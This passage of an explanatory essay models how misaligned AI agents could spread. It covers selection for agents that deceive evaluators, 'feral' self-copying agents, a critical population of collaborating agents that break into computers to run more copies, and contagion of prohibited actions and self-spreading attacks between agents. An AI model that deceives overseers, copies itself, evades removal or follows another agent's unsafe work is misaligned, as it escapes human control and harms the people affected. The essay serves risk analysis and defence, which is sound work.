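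Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. One unit of A becomes 3 units in the next generation and stays at 3. Program B has a fitness of only 1, but all its descendants have a fitness of 2, so one unit of B leads to 1, 2, 4 and 8 units over the next four generations. B's line overtakes A's in the third generation and stays ahead. Harris calls the long-run growth factor per generation the lineage exponent, which is 1 for A and 2 for B. The exponent is a geometric mean because growth multiplies, so a line that alternately quadrupled and stayed the same size would also have an exponent of 2.

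Harris proves a general version of the share-growth result. If everything in the population belongs to one of two groups, and one has a reliably higher long-run growth factor, that group's share approaches 100% however small it was at first. The theorem allows growth to vary from generation to generation, so s need not be constant. Because of this variation, tests on present AIs can miss the long-run growth advantage. For example, an evaluator who compared A and B today would conclude that A was three times as successful.

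Fitness does not have to rise in this model, since every program on a branch could design a successor less fit than itself. Harris shows that fitness will approach its highest reachable value if that value is finite and every program has at least some fixed chance of leaving a "locked" copy, which only ever reproduces itself. Locked copies preserve each improvement, and those with higher fitness outgrow the rest.

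Human control of the fitness function may not be enough to keep such a population aligned. Harris considers a case in which fitness is the sum of a program's real capability and its success at deceiving human evaluators. With locked copies and bounded fitness, both evolve to their highest reachable values. Harris suggests awarding compute for performance on objective tasks instead. Programs could still find ways to score well without doing the work, but fooling people would no longer help them multiply. The model is very simplified. Its AIs do not communicate with one another or adjust their designs to what people do, and a program's skill at deception does not affect its chance of designing a capable successor.

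### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks moves too quickly from natural selection to selfishness. Lewontin's three conditions also hold for dog breeding. Dogs vary, some leave more puppies than others, and puppies resemble their parents. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by that standard AIs are domesticated too. GPT-5 exists because OpenAI decided to build it, not because GPT-4 copied itself in the wild.

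A breeder can make s negative in the share-growth equation. If developers and customers copy helpful AIs and withdraw troublesome ones, misalignment makes an AI less likely to be copied. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the same argument and adds that selection for usefulness makes AIs submissive, even sycophantic. The danger, it argues, is that such AIs will confirm people's unrealistic beliefs.

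Market competition does not necessarily undo this. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became safer while airlines competed, because passengers, regulators and courts punished accidents. They accept that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has far more uses and even its makers do not fully understand it. They also warn that domesticated AIs can still be dangerous, since some breeders wanted vicious dogs, and an army could breed lethal AIs while controlling every step of their reproduction.

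An AI that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfish aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that this explanation is circular, because the AI must already be selfish to have such aims. But Harris's model does not depend on prior selfishness. If some programs mislead evaluators, for whatever reason, and receive more compute as a result, their descendants will become more common.

A 2026 debate concerned how much control breeders have. In *Evolvable AI*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. They object that farmers bred animals for traits such as milk or fur, which do not affect who is in control, whereas people select AIs for cognitive ability. Boudry replies in *Are the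 Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that decades of selection have given chess programs superhuman ability without making them harder to control. Müller and colleagues also argue that when many users and hobbyists can copy and modify a model, the process is more like ecology than animal breeding. Boudry responds that thousands of separate breeders produced the many kinds of dog, and that their differing aims made dogs less likely to all turn out alike.

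The chess comparison is weak because a chess program does nothing outside its game. Müller and colleagues argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that people can judge complex AIs only by how they behave in tests, which may not reveal rare but catastrophic failures. Breeders cannot select against a trait that never shows, however many breeders there are.

A small experiment illustrates how breeding can go wrong even when people control the whole process. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave arithmetic problems to groups of 20 agents that ran on the same model and differed only in their standing instructions. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money, earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong, and paid one for every token (roughly, a piece of a word) it wrote. The researchers replaced bankrupt agents with new ones, whose instructions were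 altered copies of a successful agent's. Over 25 rounds, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. The agents that saved money by writing less also calculated worse. They did not know the payment rule and received no feedback, so they could not have planned this.

In eight of the ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder. The leading founder's line grew on average from one agent in 20 to 93% of the population, which corresponds to an s of about 0.22 a round. Some of that was luck, since the leading line also reached 32% when the researchers removed agents at random. When they charged nothing for tokens and fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, accuracy rose to 94%. The experiment supports Boudry and Friederich's claim that the breeder's criteria decide the result, but it also shows that a breeder can lose a valuable trait by failing to reward it.

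*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a world in which people help restore AI lineages after setbacks. Aligned behaviour works like insurance because it earns that help, so selection can favour a mixture of aligned and self-directed behaviour over either one alone. This requires that the lineages continue to need the help and that people direct it to aligned AIs accurately enough. Below a minimum accuracy, selection favours no alignment at all, even if AIs cannot recover by themselves.

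### When people lose control of reproduction

Boudry and Friederich's reassurance would no longer hold if AIs began to copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money. Such AIs would "go feral", like domestic animals that escape and breed on their own. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection could then produce AIs that seek dominance and resist being switched off, and that this would be a grave danger.

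They add that intelligent AIs might plan their own evolution, in which case selection would still not be blind. Such planning affects which traits are likely to emerge, but it makes little difference to the share-growth equation. A misaligned group that grows faster than the others will take over whether or not it plans its expansion.

Past control gives people more time to respond if control later fails. Suppose developers hold s at −0.1 for 46 months and reduce the misaligned share from 1% to 0.01%. If control then fails and s becomes +0.1, the share takes 46 months to return to 1% and another 46 to reach half. If s instead jumps to 0.5, the share reaches half in only 18 months. Domestication may also leave traces in the AIs themselves. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay points out that feral dogs remain much friendlier to people than wolves, because they descend from animals people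 bred.

Attempts to remove feral AIs could make them harder to remove. Müller and colleagues compare this to antibiotics, which kill the most vulnerable bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Incomplete removal favours the AIs best at avoiding it, so s could rise over time. Boudry accepts this and thinks that AIs will probably go feral at some point, by accident or because someone releases them. But he expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which aligned AIs help to hunt down feral ones and neither side wins permanently. This comparison is only partly encouraging, because most computer viruses cannot invent new methods for themselves.

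Misaligned agents can grow to half of all agents even if control fails for only a few of them. Suppose that of the 10,000 misaligned agents in the original example, 9,900 remain under human control and decline relative to aligned agents at a rate of 0.1 a month, while 100 have gone rogue and grow relative to aligned agents at the same rate. The total misaligned share falls from 1% to 0.2% over almost two years. By then rogue agents make up half of the misaligned group, and the share begins to rise. It reaches 50% about 92 months after the start, almost exactly when it would have without the other 9,900.

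A government that tracked only the overall share would therefore see progress for nearly two years while the dangerous group grew tenfold. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators use measurable thresholds to decide when a deployed system has become able to evolve. On the growth view, the most useful measurement would be how fast the AIs outside human control are multiplying, even when there are only a hundred of them.

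## The view that a critical mass decides

In the share-growth equation, the growth advantage of misaligned AIs is constant, whether there are ten of them or ten million. But misaligned AIs that help one another may do better the more of them there are. A small group might then die out, while a larger group of the same AIs might take over. On the critical-mass view, safety depends on keeping the group of misaligned AIs below the size at which it starts to grow.

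### A tipping share

A simple game shows how such a threshold can arise. Agents meet in random pairs. Two misaligned agents work together and gain 3 units of resources each, two aligned agents gain 1 unit each, and a mixed pair gains nothing. Each type grows in proportion to its average gain. If x is the misaligned share, the average gain is 3x for a misaligned agent and 1 − x for an aligned one, so the misaligned agents' growth advantage is 4x − 1.

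This advantage is zero when x is 25%. At 24% it is slightly negative, so the misaligned share falls, which makes the advantage more negative, and the misaligned agents die out. At 26% it is slightly positive, so the misaligned share grows until no aligned agents remain. Hawks and doves also have a balance point, but their population returns to it after a disturbance instead of moving further away.

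In general, if a misaligned pair gains a units each and an aligned pair gains b, the tipping share is b/(a + b). A misaligned share of 1% would be enough only if misaligned pairs gained 99 times as much as aligned ones. This is reassuring only if agents meet at random. If misaligned agents can find each other, so that more than a third of their meetings are with their own kind even when they are rare, the 25% threshold disappears and they can spread from any starting share.

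If a critical mass decides the outcome, cutting the misaligned share from 30% to 20% would reverse the outcome permanently, whereas on the growth view the cut would only delay the outcome. Cutting the share from 1% to 0.1% would achieve little, because the misaligned agents were already dying out.

### Collaboration and the critical population

Ecologists call this pattern the strong Allee effect. In 1932, Warder Allee and Bowen found that goldfish in water containing colloidal silver survived longer in a group than alone. The effect is weak if living in a group only helps a population grow faster, and strong if a population below a certain size shrinks. In October 2026, Crawley and Tanaka applied the idea to misaligned AI agents that break into computers and use them to run more agents.

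They start with agents that work alone. In each round, every agent tries once to add further agents and succeeds with probability q. A success adds κ agents on average, and the group loses a fraction μ of its members. A group of N agents therefore gains κqN and loses μN, and it grows only if

q > μ/κ

If each success adds one agent and the group loses 20% of its members per round, agents need a success rate above 20% for the group to grow. The group's size doesn't matter, because gains and losses are both proportional to it.

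Collaborating agents instead make one joint attempt per round, which succeeds with probability p(N). A success adds κN agents, assuming every member can use a way in once the group has found it. The condition for growth is now p(N) > μ/κ. The required success rate is the same as before, but a larger group is more likely to reach it.

To work out how success depends on size, Crawley and Tanaka model an attempt as a search through a branching tree. The agents have to find an opening, get access, install a model and check that it runs. Each step offers several options, only some of which work. Searching one step deeper multiplies the number of paths, and so the work, by a constant factor. Crawley and Tanaka assume that each extra step also solves a constant fraction of the cases that have failed so far. Each doubling of the work therefore reduces the chance of failure by the same proportion.

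If twice as many agents do twice as much useful work, the chance of failure is

1 − p(N) = (1 − p_ref) × (N/N_ref)^(−β)

Here N_ref is the size of a group that someone has tested, p_ref is its success rate, and β is the collaboration gain, which measures how quickly failure becomes less likely as the group grows. The critical population is the size at which success reaches the required rate, p_crit = μ/κ:

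N_crit = N_ref × ((1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit))^(1/β)

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests up to 16 agents and finds a success rate of 10%, but growth requires 20%. The collaboration gain is 0.035, so each doubling of the group lowers the chance of failure by only about 2.4% of its value. Lowering it from 90% to 80% takes almost five doublings, so the critical population is 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463. The laboratory would see its 16 agents dwindle and might conclude that they were safe, yet a population of 500 identical agents would grow on average.

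The threshold is very sensitive to the numbers that go into it, because the exponent 1/β is almost 29.

| Success rate of 16 agents | Success rate needed | Collaboration gain | Critical population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.035 | 463 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.07 | 86 |
| 15% | 20% | 0.035 | 90 |
| 10% | 30% | 0.035 | about 21,000 |
| 10% | 40% | 0.035 | about 1.7 million |

The last two rows show the effect of removal. If a success doubles the group (κ = 1), the success rate needed equals the fraction of agents removed per round. Raising that fraction from 20% to 30% raises the critical population from 463 to about 21,000. The critical population falls again as models become more capable. Once a single agent can succeed more than 20% of the time, a 20% removal rate no longer creates a threshold, and a group of misaligned agents of any size can grow.

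With these numbers and a removal rate of 20%, the number of misaligned agents in the government's example would grow by about 8% per round on average if all 10,000 collaborated. Cutting them to 1,000 would slow their growth to about 2%, and they would be back to 10,000 after about 50 rounds. Cutting them to 100 would make their number shrink by about 4% per round. The government could also leave all 10,000 in place and raise the removal rate to 30%, which would put them below the critical population.

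### A number or a share

The critical population in this model is an absolute number, whereas the threshold in the coordination game was a share of the population. In a population of a million, 463 agents are less than 0.05%. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. Among a hundred million agents, 463 would be fewer than one in 200,000. No realistic improvement in alignment would guarantee a misaligned share that small.

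Adding aligned agents therefore protects against a threshold set as a share of the population, but not against one set as a fixed number. If misaligned agents need a 25% share to tip a population, they need 250,000 in a population of one million and 25 million in a population of 100 million. If they need 463 collaborators, that number is the same in both populations, unless the additional aligned agents make break-ins harder or removal faster.

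Safety depends on how many misaligned agents work together. If ten thousand agents were split into a hundred isolated groups of 100, each group would be below the threshold of 463 and would shrink. Cutting the links between agents could therefore be as effective as reducing their number. Nobody knows what the critical population would be for agents like those that attacked Hugging Face.

### Experiments with committed minorities

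Nobody has observed an AI population taking off in the way Crawley and Tanaka describe, but researchers have measured tipping shares in groups of language models. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) used a game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick the letter Q or M. Each gains 100 points if the letters match and loses 50 if they do not. Each agent sees a record of its last few games, but its instructions do not mention a wider group.

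The researchers started each group in full agreement on one letter. They then added a committed minority of agents that always picked the other letter, and looked for the smallest minority that could convert everyone else. Three of the models played in groups of 24 and one in groups of 48. The size needed depended on which letter the group had agreed on, because groups that started without a history settled on M more often than on Q.

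| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any outside push. In comparable experiments with people, which Ashery and colleagues cite, the threshold was 25%. The AI thresholds vary too widely for any single figure to serve as a safe share for all models. They also vary within a model, since one agent could move a group of 48 from Q to M, but it took six to move the group back.

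These groups are tiny, and chance could matter less in larger ones. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) simulated much larger populations in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history, then drew from those probabilities instead of running the model each time. Beyond a certain size, populations that reached agreement always agreed on the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the pair of words.

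Using the same method, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found in *Indirect tipping* that as populations grow, the share needed to overturn a convention may rise or fall at first but then settles at a fixed value. This matches the coordination game but not Crawley and Tanaka's model. The fixed values were again very uneven. In populations of a DeepSeek model, a committed minority of 3% could shift agreement from the word "sadness" to "joy", while the reverse shift took more than 63%.

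A minority can sometimes succeed with fewer agents if it promotes an intermediate word first. In one simulated population of a Qwen model, moving from "sadness" to "fear" directly took 17% of the agents, but 14% were enough if they briefly promoted "surprise" first. Fewer than a tenth of the routes through one intermediate word needed less total commitment than the direct route. Flint and colleagues also found that a committed group could often stop its campaign before the population had fully switched, and the switch would still complete. So if a government removes misaligned agents after a tipping point, the behaviour they overturned may not return.

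A minority's position in a network can matter more than its size. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed 10,000 simulated agents on networks in which most agents had a handful of neighbours and a few had dozens. The median share of committed agents needed to tip the population was about 3% when they held the best-connected positions, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they had the fewest connections. Someone who counted misaligned agents but ignored who talked to whom could therefore misjudge the danger more than tenfold.

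Networks also changed the threshold for minorities at random positions. In a population of the model Phi-4, the median share needed to overturn the preferred word fell from 29% when everyone could meet everyone to 13% when each agent had four neighbours. For Llama 3.1, it rose from 24% to 31%.

It is hard to say how much these experiments reveal about misalignment. The agents had nothing to lose by switching from one letter to another. An agent that abandoned a safety rule might be corrected, which would raise the tipping share, or might gain an advantage over agents that kept the rule, which would lower it. Each population also consisted of copies of a single model, and none of the models was among today's most capable. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites warnings that language models behave inconsistently in social simulations.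 That is a serious problem when the models stand in for people, but less so here, because the models' own behaviour is the subject.

The idea of a tipping share also assumes that agents tend to follow the majority. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) discusses a rule by De Marzo, Castellano and García that describes this tendency with a single number, the majority force. When agents update their opinions, a small majority lead is multiplied by roughly this number, so the lead grows into a consensus only if the number is above 1. For some models, it falls below 1 in large enough groups. In groups that large, an aligned majority could not rely on conformity to keep its members aligned.

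### How well the model's assumptions hold

Crawley and Tanaka present their model as a starting point, not a forecast. One assumption they list is that a group loses the same fraction of its agents each round, whatever its size. But larger groups may be easier to notice. In the example with a threshold of 463, a group that grows tenfold from there raises its success rate from 20% to about 26%. If the fraction lost rises by more than 6 percentage points over the same range, the larger group shrinks.

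Defenders might also remove a smaller share of the group as it grows, which would create a critical mass even if the agents don't collaborate. Suppose misaligned agents working alone add 5% to their number each round, and defenders can shut down at most 100 agents per round. A group of 1,000 gains 50 agents per round, so defenders can shrink it. A group of 10,000 gains 500 and keeps growing even if defenders shut down 100. The break-even point is 2,000 agents, and it rises in proportion to the defenders' capacity.

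Another assumption is that resources do not run out, so that a successful attempt by 10,000 agents adds ten times as many agents as one by 1,000. This is doubtful for many kinds of break-in. If a success never made room for more than 500 new agents, a group just above the threshold of 463 would level off at around 500 instead of continuing to grow. Unlimited growth requires each success to give access to resources that can expand with the group, such as through a flaw in software that runs on millions of machines.

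The growth equation also tracks averages, which can be misleading when each round depends on one joint attempt. If a success doubles the group and 20% of the original members drop out each round, 1,000 agents have a 22% chance of becoming 1,800 and a 78% chance of becoming 800. The average result is 1,021. But long-run growth depends on the geometric mean, as in Harris's model, and a group of about this size typically shrinks by around 4% per round. Typical growth would require a success rate of about 27.5%, which takes about 7,800 agents instead of 463. The gap between these two group sizes narrows if the group makes many small attempts instead of a few large ones.

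The existence of a threshold depends most on the assumption that agents can pool their work. Crawley and Tanaka tried several alternatives. If useful work grows more slowly than the group, in proportion to N^0.72, the threshold rises from 463 to about 1,700. If a bottleneck such as a shared communication channel makes useful work level off at around 1,500 agents, the threshold is about 550, but it disappears if the collaboration gain is below about 0.026. If crowding makes very large groups less productive, only groups of between about 760 and 2,600 members grow.

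*Agensh* (2026) provides some evidence on pooled work. It reports tests of up to 1,024 agents on software tasks with a six-hour limit. On a task involving the document converter pandoc, the share of tests passed rose from 34% with one agent to 51% with 128 and 55% with 1,024. The average over five tasks rose from 19% with one agent to 29% with 128. Treating these shares as success rates gives a collaboration gain of about 0.056 for the pandoc task and 0.026 for the average. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, the threshold would be about 130 agents with the pandoc gain and 1,600 with the average gain.

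Crawley and Tanaka made a similar check using OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of writing working attacks for known software flaws. The collaboration gain was between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the model did, so their example value of 0.035 is plausible for this kind of work. However, each estimate rests on only three group sizes, the largest being 16, and none of these tests measured whether agents could set up more agents.

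In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) is sceptical that many agents working in parallel bring dramatic gains in capability. The size of these gains matters a lot in the formula. With a collaboration gain of 0.01 instead of 0.035, the critical population in the example would be about 2 million.

### Raising population sizes gradually

Crawley and Tanaka propose "population pacing", in which developers increase the number of agents they deploy in stages. At each stage, developers would measure in a controlled environment how success at hacking or at copying a model to outside servers changes with the size of the group. They would also estimate how many agents a successful attempt could add and how fast defenders could remove them. They would then calculate the critical population and keep deployments below it, repeating the work for every new generation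 of models. OpenAI has published results on hacking-related tasks only for groups of up to 16 agents, though it has run about 10,000 at once.

The proposal addresses a real gap, but small tests cannot estimate the critical population precisely enough. If a laboratory gives 16 agents 100 attempts and sees 10 successes, the true rate could easily be 7% or 13%, which would put the critical population at about 1,200 or about 180, respectively. An error in the estimated collaboration gain would widen the range further. Developers would need to test groups close to the size they intend to deploy, in an environment that a growing group could not escape.

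Pacing also restrains only the developers who practise it. A group of misaligned agents could include agents from several companies, or copies of freely available models that nobody is counting. A developer could keep its own deployment at 400 agents, and those agents could still bring such a group past 463.

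## When bad behaviour spreads from agent to agent

Misaligned agents can grow in number by recruiting agents that are already running. If many of the 990,000 aligned agents in the government's example would copy what a misaligned agent does, the 10,000 misaligned ones are only the first cases. On the contagion view, safety depends on how easily agents pick up bad behaviour from one another.

An affected agent here is one that has taken up the misaligned behaviour, whether it started the behaviour or copied it. Its weights need not change. Wu and colleagues treat being affected as a property of a session, which is a single run of an agent with its own history of messages and actions. One copy of a model can therefore be affected while another works normally, and restarting the affected copy with a clean history can return it to normal.

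### The reproduction number

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of further agents that one affected agent affects before it recovers or someone removes it. It has three factors:

R = contacts per day × chance of adoption per contact × days affected

Suppose an affected agent passes work to ten others a day, each has a 5% chance of adopting the behaviour, and the agent stays affected for three days. R is then 10 × 0.05 × 3, or 1.5. *Biological Properties of SARS-CoV-2 Variants* lists the same three factors for a virus. Halving any one of these factors halves R, so a defender could lower R to 0.75 by cutting contacts to five a day, making agents half as likely to adopt the behaviour, or catching affected agents in half the time.

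Each round of spread is larger than the last if R is above 1 and smaller if R is below 1. If R stays at 1.5, 100 affected agents affect 150 others, who affect 225 more, and the tenth round adds almost 5,800. If R stays at 0.75, the same 100 agents affect 75 others, then 56, and the tenth round adds about six. In an outbreak, R starts at R0, its value when all other agents are unaffected, and falls as more contacts go to agents that have already caught the behaviour.

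Each agent's contacts can increase as the population grows. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a security analysis of AI trading systems, considers a forum where every agent reads every post. Even the most resistant model in its comparison would cross the threshold once the forum had more than ten agents. About 1,200 agents used the secret message board in the Hugging Face incident. If all of them had read every post, a single post's R would have been below 1 only if fewer than about one in 1,200 readers followed it.

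### When the starting number matters

If R is below 1, every chain of transmission ends. Epidemiologists call such chains "stuttering chains", and *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution* gives monkeypox and H5N1 bird flu as examples of diseases that have produced them in people. One affected agent leads to R others, then R² and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − R) cases including the first. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* (Arinaminpathy and McLean, 2009) gives the same formula for average outbreak size.

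At R = 0.8, each seed (an agent affected at the start) therefore yields five cases, so the 10,000 misaligned agents in the example would lead to a total of about 50,000. If the government cut the misaligned share tenfold, to 1,000 agents, the total would also fall tenfold, to about 5,000. Lowering R from 0.8 to 0.5 would help less, since 10,000 seeds would still lead to about 20,000 cases.

Above 1, the seeds hardly affect the final total. Let x₀ be the share of agents affected at the start and z the share affected at any point. If the affected agents each pass the behaviour to R0 others on average, chosen at random, then an average agent receives R0 × z transmissions, and its chance of receiving none is e^(−R0 × z). An agent escapes only if it was not a seed and receives none, so

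1 − z = (1 − x₀) × e^(−R0 × z)

*The impact of spatial and social structure on an SIR epidemic* derives this equation from the standard epidemic model, in which everyone who recovers becomes resistant. Here are its results for a million agents.

| R0 | Total affected, from 10,000 seeds | Total affected, from 1,000 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.8 | 45,000 | 4,900 |
| 1.2 | 348,000 | 318,000 |
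| 1.5 | 594,000 | 584,000 |
| 2.5 | 894,000 | 893,000 |

The totals at an R0 of 0.8 are a little below five per seed because some transmissions reach agents that already have the behaviour. At an R0 of 1.5, a tenfold cut in the misaligned share reduces the number of affected agents by only 10,000 from 594,000, while lowering R0 to 1.2 reduces it by almost 250,000.

Wu and colleagues do not assume that recovery makes an agent resistant. If recovered agents can catch the behaviour again, an outbreak settles at a steady level instead of dying out, with a share of 1 − 1/R0 of agents affected at any time. At an R0 of 1.5, that is a third of all agents, regardless of how many were affected at the start.

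The number of seeds affects whether an outbreak starts, because early chains can die out by chance even when R0 is above 1. In the simplest branching model, which Arinaminpathy and McLean use, the probability that n seeds all die out is 1/R0ⁿ. At an R0 of 1.5, a single seed dies out two times in three, but with ten seeds, all ten die out only about 2% of the time. Cutting the number of seeds from ten to one would therefore make an outbreak much less likely, while cutting it from 10,000 to 1,000 would make almost no difference, because an outbreak is practically certain either way.

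New seeds also keep arriving. Wu and colleagues point out that lapses can be rare per decision and still be frequent in a large population. If a million agents each make ten decisions a day and one decision in a million goes wrong, ten seeds appear every day, and an outbreak will probably start on the first day. If developers made lapses a hundred times rarer, one seed would appear every ten days, and the average wait for an outbreak would be a month. Better alignment would then delay the outbreak, as on the growth view, but a modest reduction in R0 could prevent it.

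When R is below 1, small numbers can also matter because a behaviour may change as it spreads. Arinaminpathy and McLean simulated a virus that needed several mutations before it could spread among people. In one run, where the early mutations made almost no difference to how well it spread, the virus entered the human population 6,173 times before it took off, and only 0.16% of the outbreaks went beyond two cases. After a long record of failed outbreaks, the next one will very probably fail too, but a later one could still take off. If misaligned behaviour can change in the same way, every affected agent is another chance for a more contagious version to appear.

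### The share of agents that must resist

Suppose a share v of the agents will not adopt the behaviour however often they meet it. Only the remaining 1 − v of contacts can pass it on, so R falls to R0 × (1 − v). Setting this below 1 gives

v > 1 − 1/R0

*Exploring Voluntary Vaccinating Behaviors using Evolutionary N-person Threshold Games* derives the same threshold for vaccination, where it is called the herd immunity threshold. The threshold is a third of the population for an R0 of 1.5, 80% for an R0 of 5 and 95% for an R0 of 20. Not every agent has to resist, because resistant agents stop chains of transmission before they reach the susceptible agents further along.

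An aligned agent is not necessarily resistant, since it may never start a forbidden shortcut but still follow one that another agent started. If all 990,000 aligned agents in the example were susceptible, an aligned share of 99% would give no herd immunity.

The formula also assumes that resistant agents are spread evenly through the population. If one company's agents are all resistant while another's are all susceptible and talk mostly to each other, an outbreak can spread through the second company's agents as if the population had no resistant agents. Copies of one model are likely to be susceptible to the same things. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* notes that identical agents lack the variation that would otherwise slow an outbreak. But a developer that finds a way to make one copy resistant can update all the others.

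### How readily agents follow a bad example

Wu and colleagues measured the chance of adoption in 20 scenarios, including incident response, medical communication and finance. In each, an agent could take one prohibited action or resolve the matter safely. The agent received a normal task, a direct request to take the prohibited action, or unfinished work from another model that had been altered to refuse less. In the third condition, the other model had prepared the prohibited action but not carried it out, and the only new instruction was to continue. The figures are the percentages of scenarios in which the agent carried out the prohibited action.

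| Model | Normal task | Direct harmful request | Another agent's unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Testing these agents only on normal tasks would find harm in 0–5% of cases, but exposure to another agent's unsafe work raised this to 40–95%. Testing direct requests would also miss part of the problem, because GLM-5.3 did the harmful thing in only a fifth of the scenarios when asked outright, but in more than half when it took over the harmful task half finished.

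Wu and colleagues ran each scenario only once per condition, and they calculate that finding no harm in 20 normal tasks is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%. The exposure was also unusually strong. When they handed over only the first quarter, half or three quarters of the unsafe work, DeepSeek V4 Flash did no harm and GLM-5.3 Flash did harm in 5–20% of scenarios. However, DeepSeek ran out of time or left the task unresolved rather than correcting the course. GLM did harm only when the part it received included a complete action ready to carry out. An ordinary message from a misaligned colleague might therefore have much less effect than the full handover, which led to harm in 40–95% of scenarios.

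If every agent that followed the bad example also passed it on, R would exceed 1 once each affected agent reached more than about 1.1 others at an adoption rate of 95%, or 2.5 at a rate of 40%. But Wu and colleagues did not measure whether agents pass it on. They separately checked 14 set-ups for testing agents and showed that in one of them, runs that were meant to be separate could exchange information. They therefore found a possible route for contagion and agents susceptible to it, but did not show a self-sustaining outbreak.

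Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tracked how ideas spread from agent to agent. They used an automated search to help write messages meant to persuade an agent to adopt a belief and pass it on. They released these messages in teams of six coding agents and in long chains of agents that met in pairs and remembered only what was in their files between sessions. If each meeting converts an agent with probability p, an idea tends to spread once a converted agent meets more than 1/p others.

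Some ideas persisted through ten meetings in a row. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones, and the stronger models tended to resist them. In the coding teams, the belief that AIs should dominate humans spread among agents that ran on Gemini 3 Flash but not among those on GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agents with a short warning in their standing instructions were almost completely immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

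They also found that an idea can keep spreading while it loses its content. As agents restated a belief in their own words, it often became milder, until little remained except the habit of passing it on. A behaviour with a high R may therefore be harmless by the time it is common, so R alone does not measure danger. Arinaminpathy and McLean's virus changed in the opposite direction, and nobody knows which change would be more common among large numbers of agents.

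Behaviour can also shift without anyone trying to spread it. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reports that ordinary agents became more anti-social after playing competitive games, especially against malicious opponents. Such effects are easy to overestimate. *Contagion Networks* (2026) measured how strongly one agent's preferences influence another's and found an average of 0.20. A value below 1 means that an effect fades as it passes along a chain. Random feedback produced an apparent influence of 0.13, so about two thirds of the measured shift may not be contagion.

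### Projected and measured outbreaks

Two studies from 2026 estimated R for deliberate attacks that spread by themselves. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested one such attack on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal AI agents. In 2,250 trials with five models, the attack's success rate ranged from 40% to 84%, depending on the model. They then projected its spread among 40,000 agents, assuming that each affected agent contacted five others per cycle of interaction and that people cleaned up 5% of the affected agents per cycle. This gave an R0 between 21 and 32.

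Their formula, with p for the success rate and r for the removal rate, is

R0 = ln(1 + 5p) / −ln(1 − r)

Raising the removal rate to 50% per cycle lowers R0 to between 1.6 and 2.4. The outbreak still grows, but stopping it requires far fewer agents to resist.

| Removal per cycle | R0 | Resistant share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21–32 | 95–97% |
| 50% | 1.6–2.4 | 37–58% |

Removal and resistance can therefore partly substitute for each other. Removal alone would have to reach 67–81% per cycle, depending on the model, to bring R0 down to 1. Cutting contacts from five per cycle to one would also help. With an average success rate of 63% and 50% removal, R0 would then be about 0.7 and the outbreak would die out.

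The exact values depend on how the model treats time. Zhang and colleagues convert the rates per cycle into continuous ones. If we instead multiply contacts, success rate and average duration, an agent that stays affected for two cycles affects 4.0 to 8.4 others, and 75–88% of agents would have to resist to stop the spread. (Zhang and colleagues also use "R0" for the 2.0 to 4.2 new cases per affected agent per cycle, which leaves out duration.) These are projections for a population that mixes at random. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread in reality, where people may notice what is happening and agents also attend to other messages.

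The share of agents that resist may depend more on settings than on the models' character. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the strictest written warnings cut the attack's success rate only from 65% to 37%, a much weaker effect than Papadopoulos and colleagues found for persuasive ideas. An isolation setting built into OpenClaw stopped the attack every time, but none of the 82 public configuration files that Zhang and colleagues could analyse had it switched on.

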